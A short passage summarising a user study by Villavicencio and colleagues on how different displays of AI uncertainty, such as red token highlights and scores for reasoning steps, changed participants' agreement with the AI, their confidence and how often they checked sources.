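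The red highlights made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. When shown scores for reasoning steps, participants also searched less and visited the links less often, so they used the display as a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues think the questions may have been too hard for an improvement to show.

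We can't tell from this experiment whether the level of detail caused these differences, because the displays also looked different and used different kinds of scores. The highlights came from token probabilities, and the other scores came from the model's stated confidence. The researchers chose the methods that suit each level of detail in practice, which makes the comparison realistic. The scores also came from an ordinary model and were often high when it was wrong. Highlighting a few words in red may have made the remaining words look more reliable than they were.
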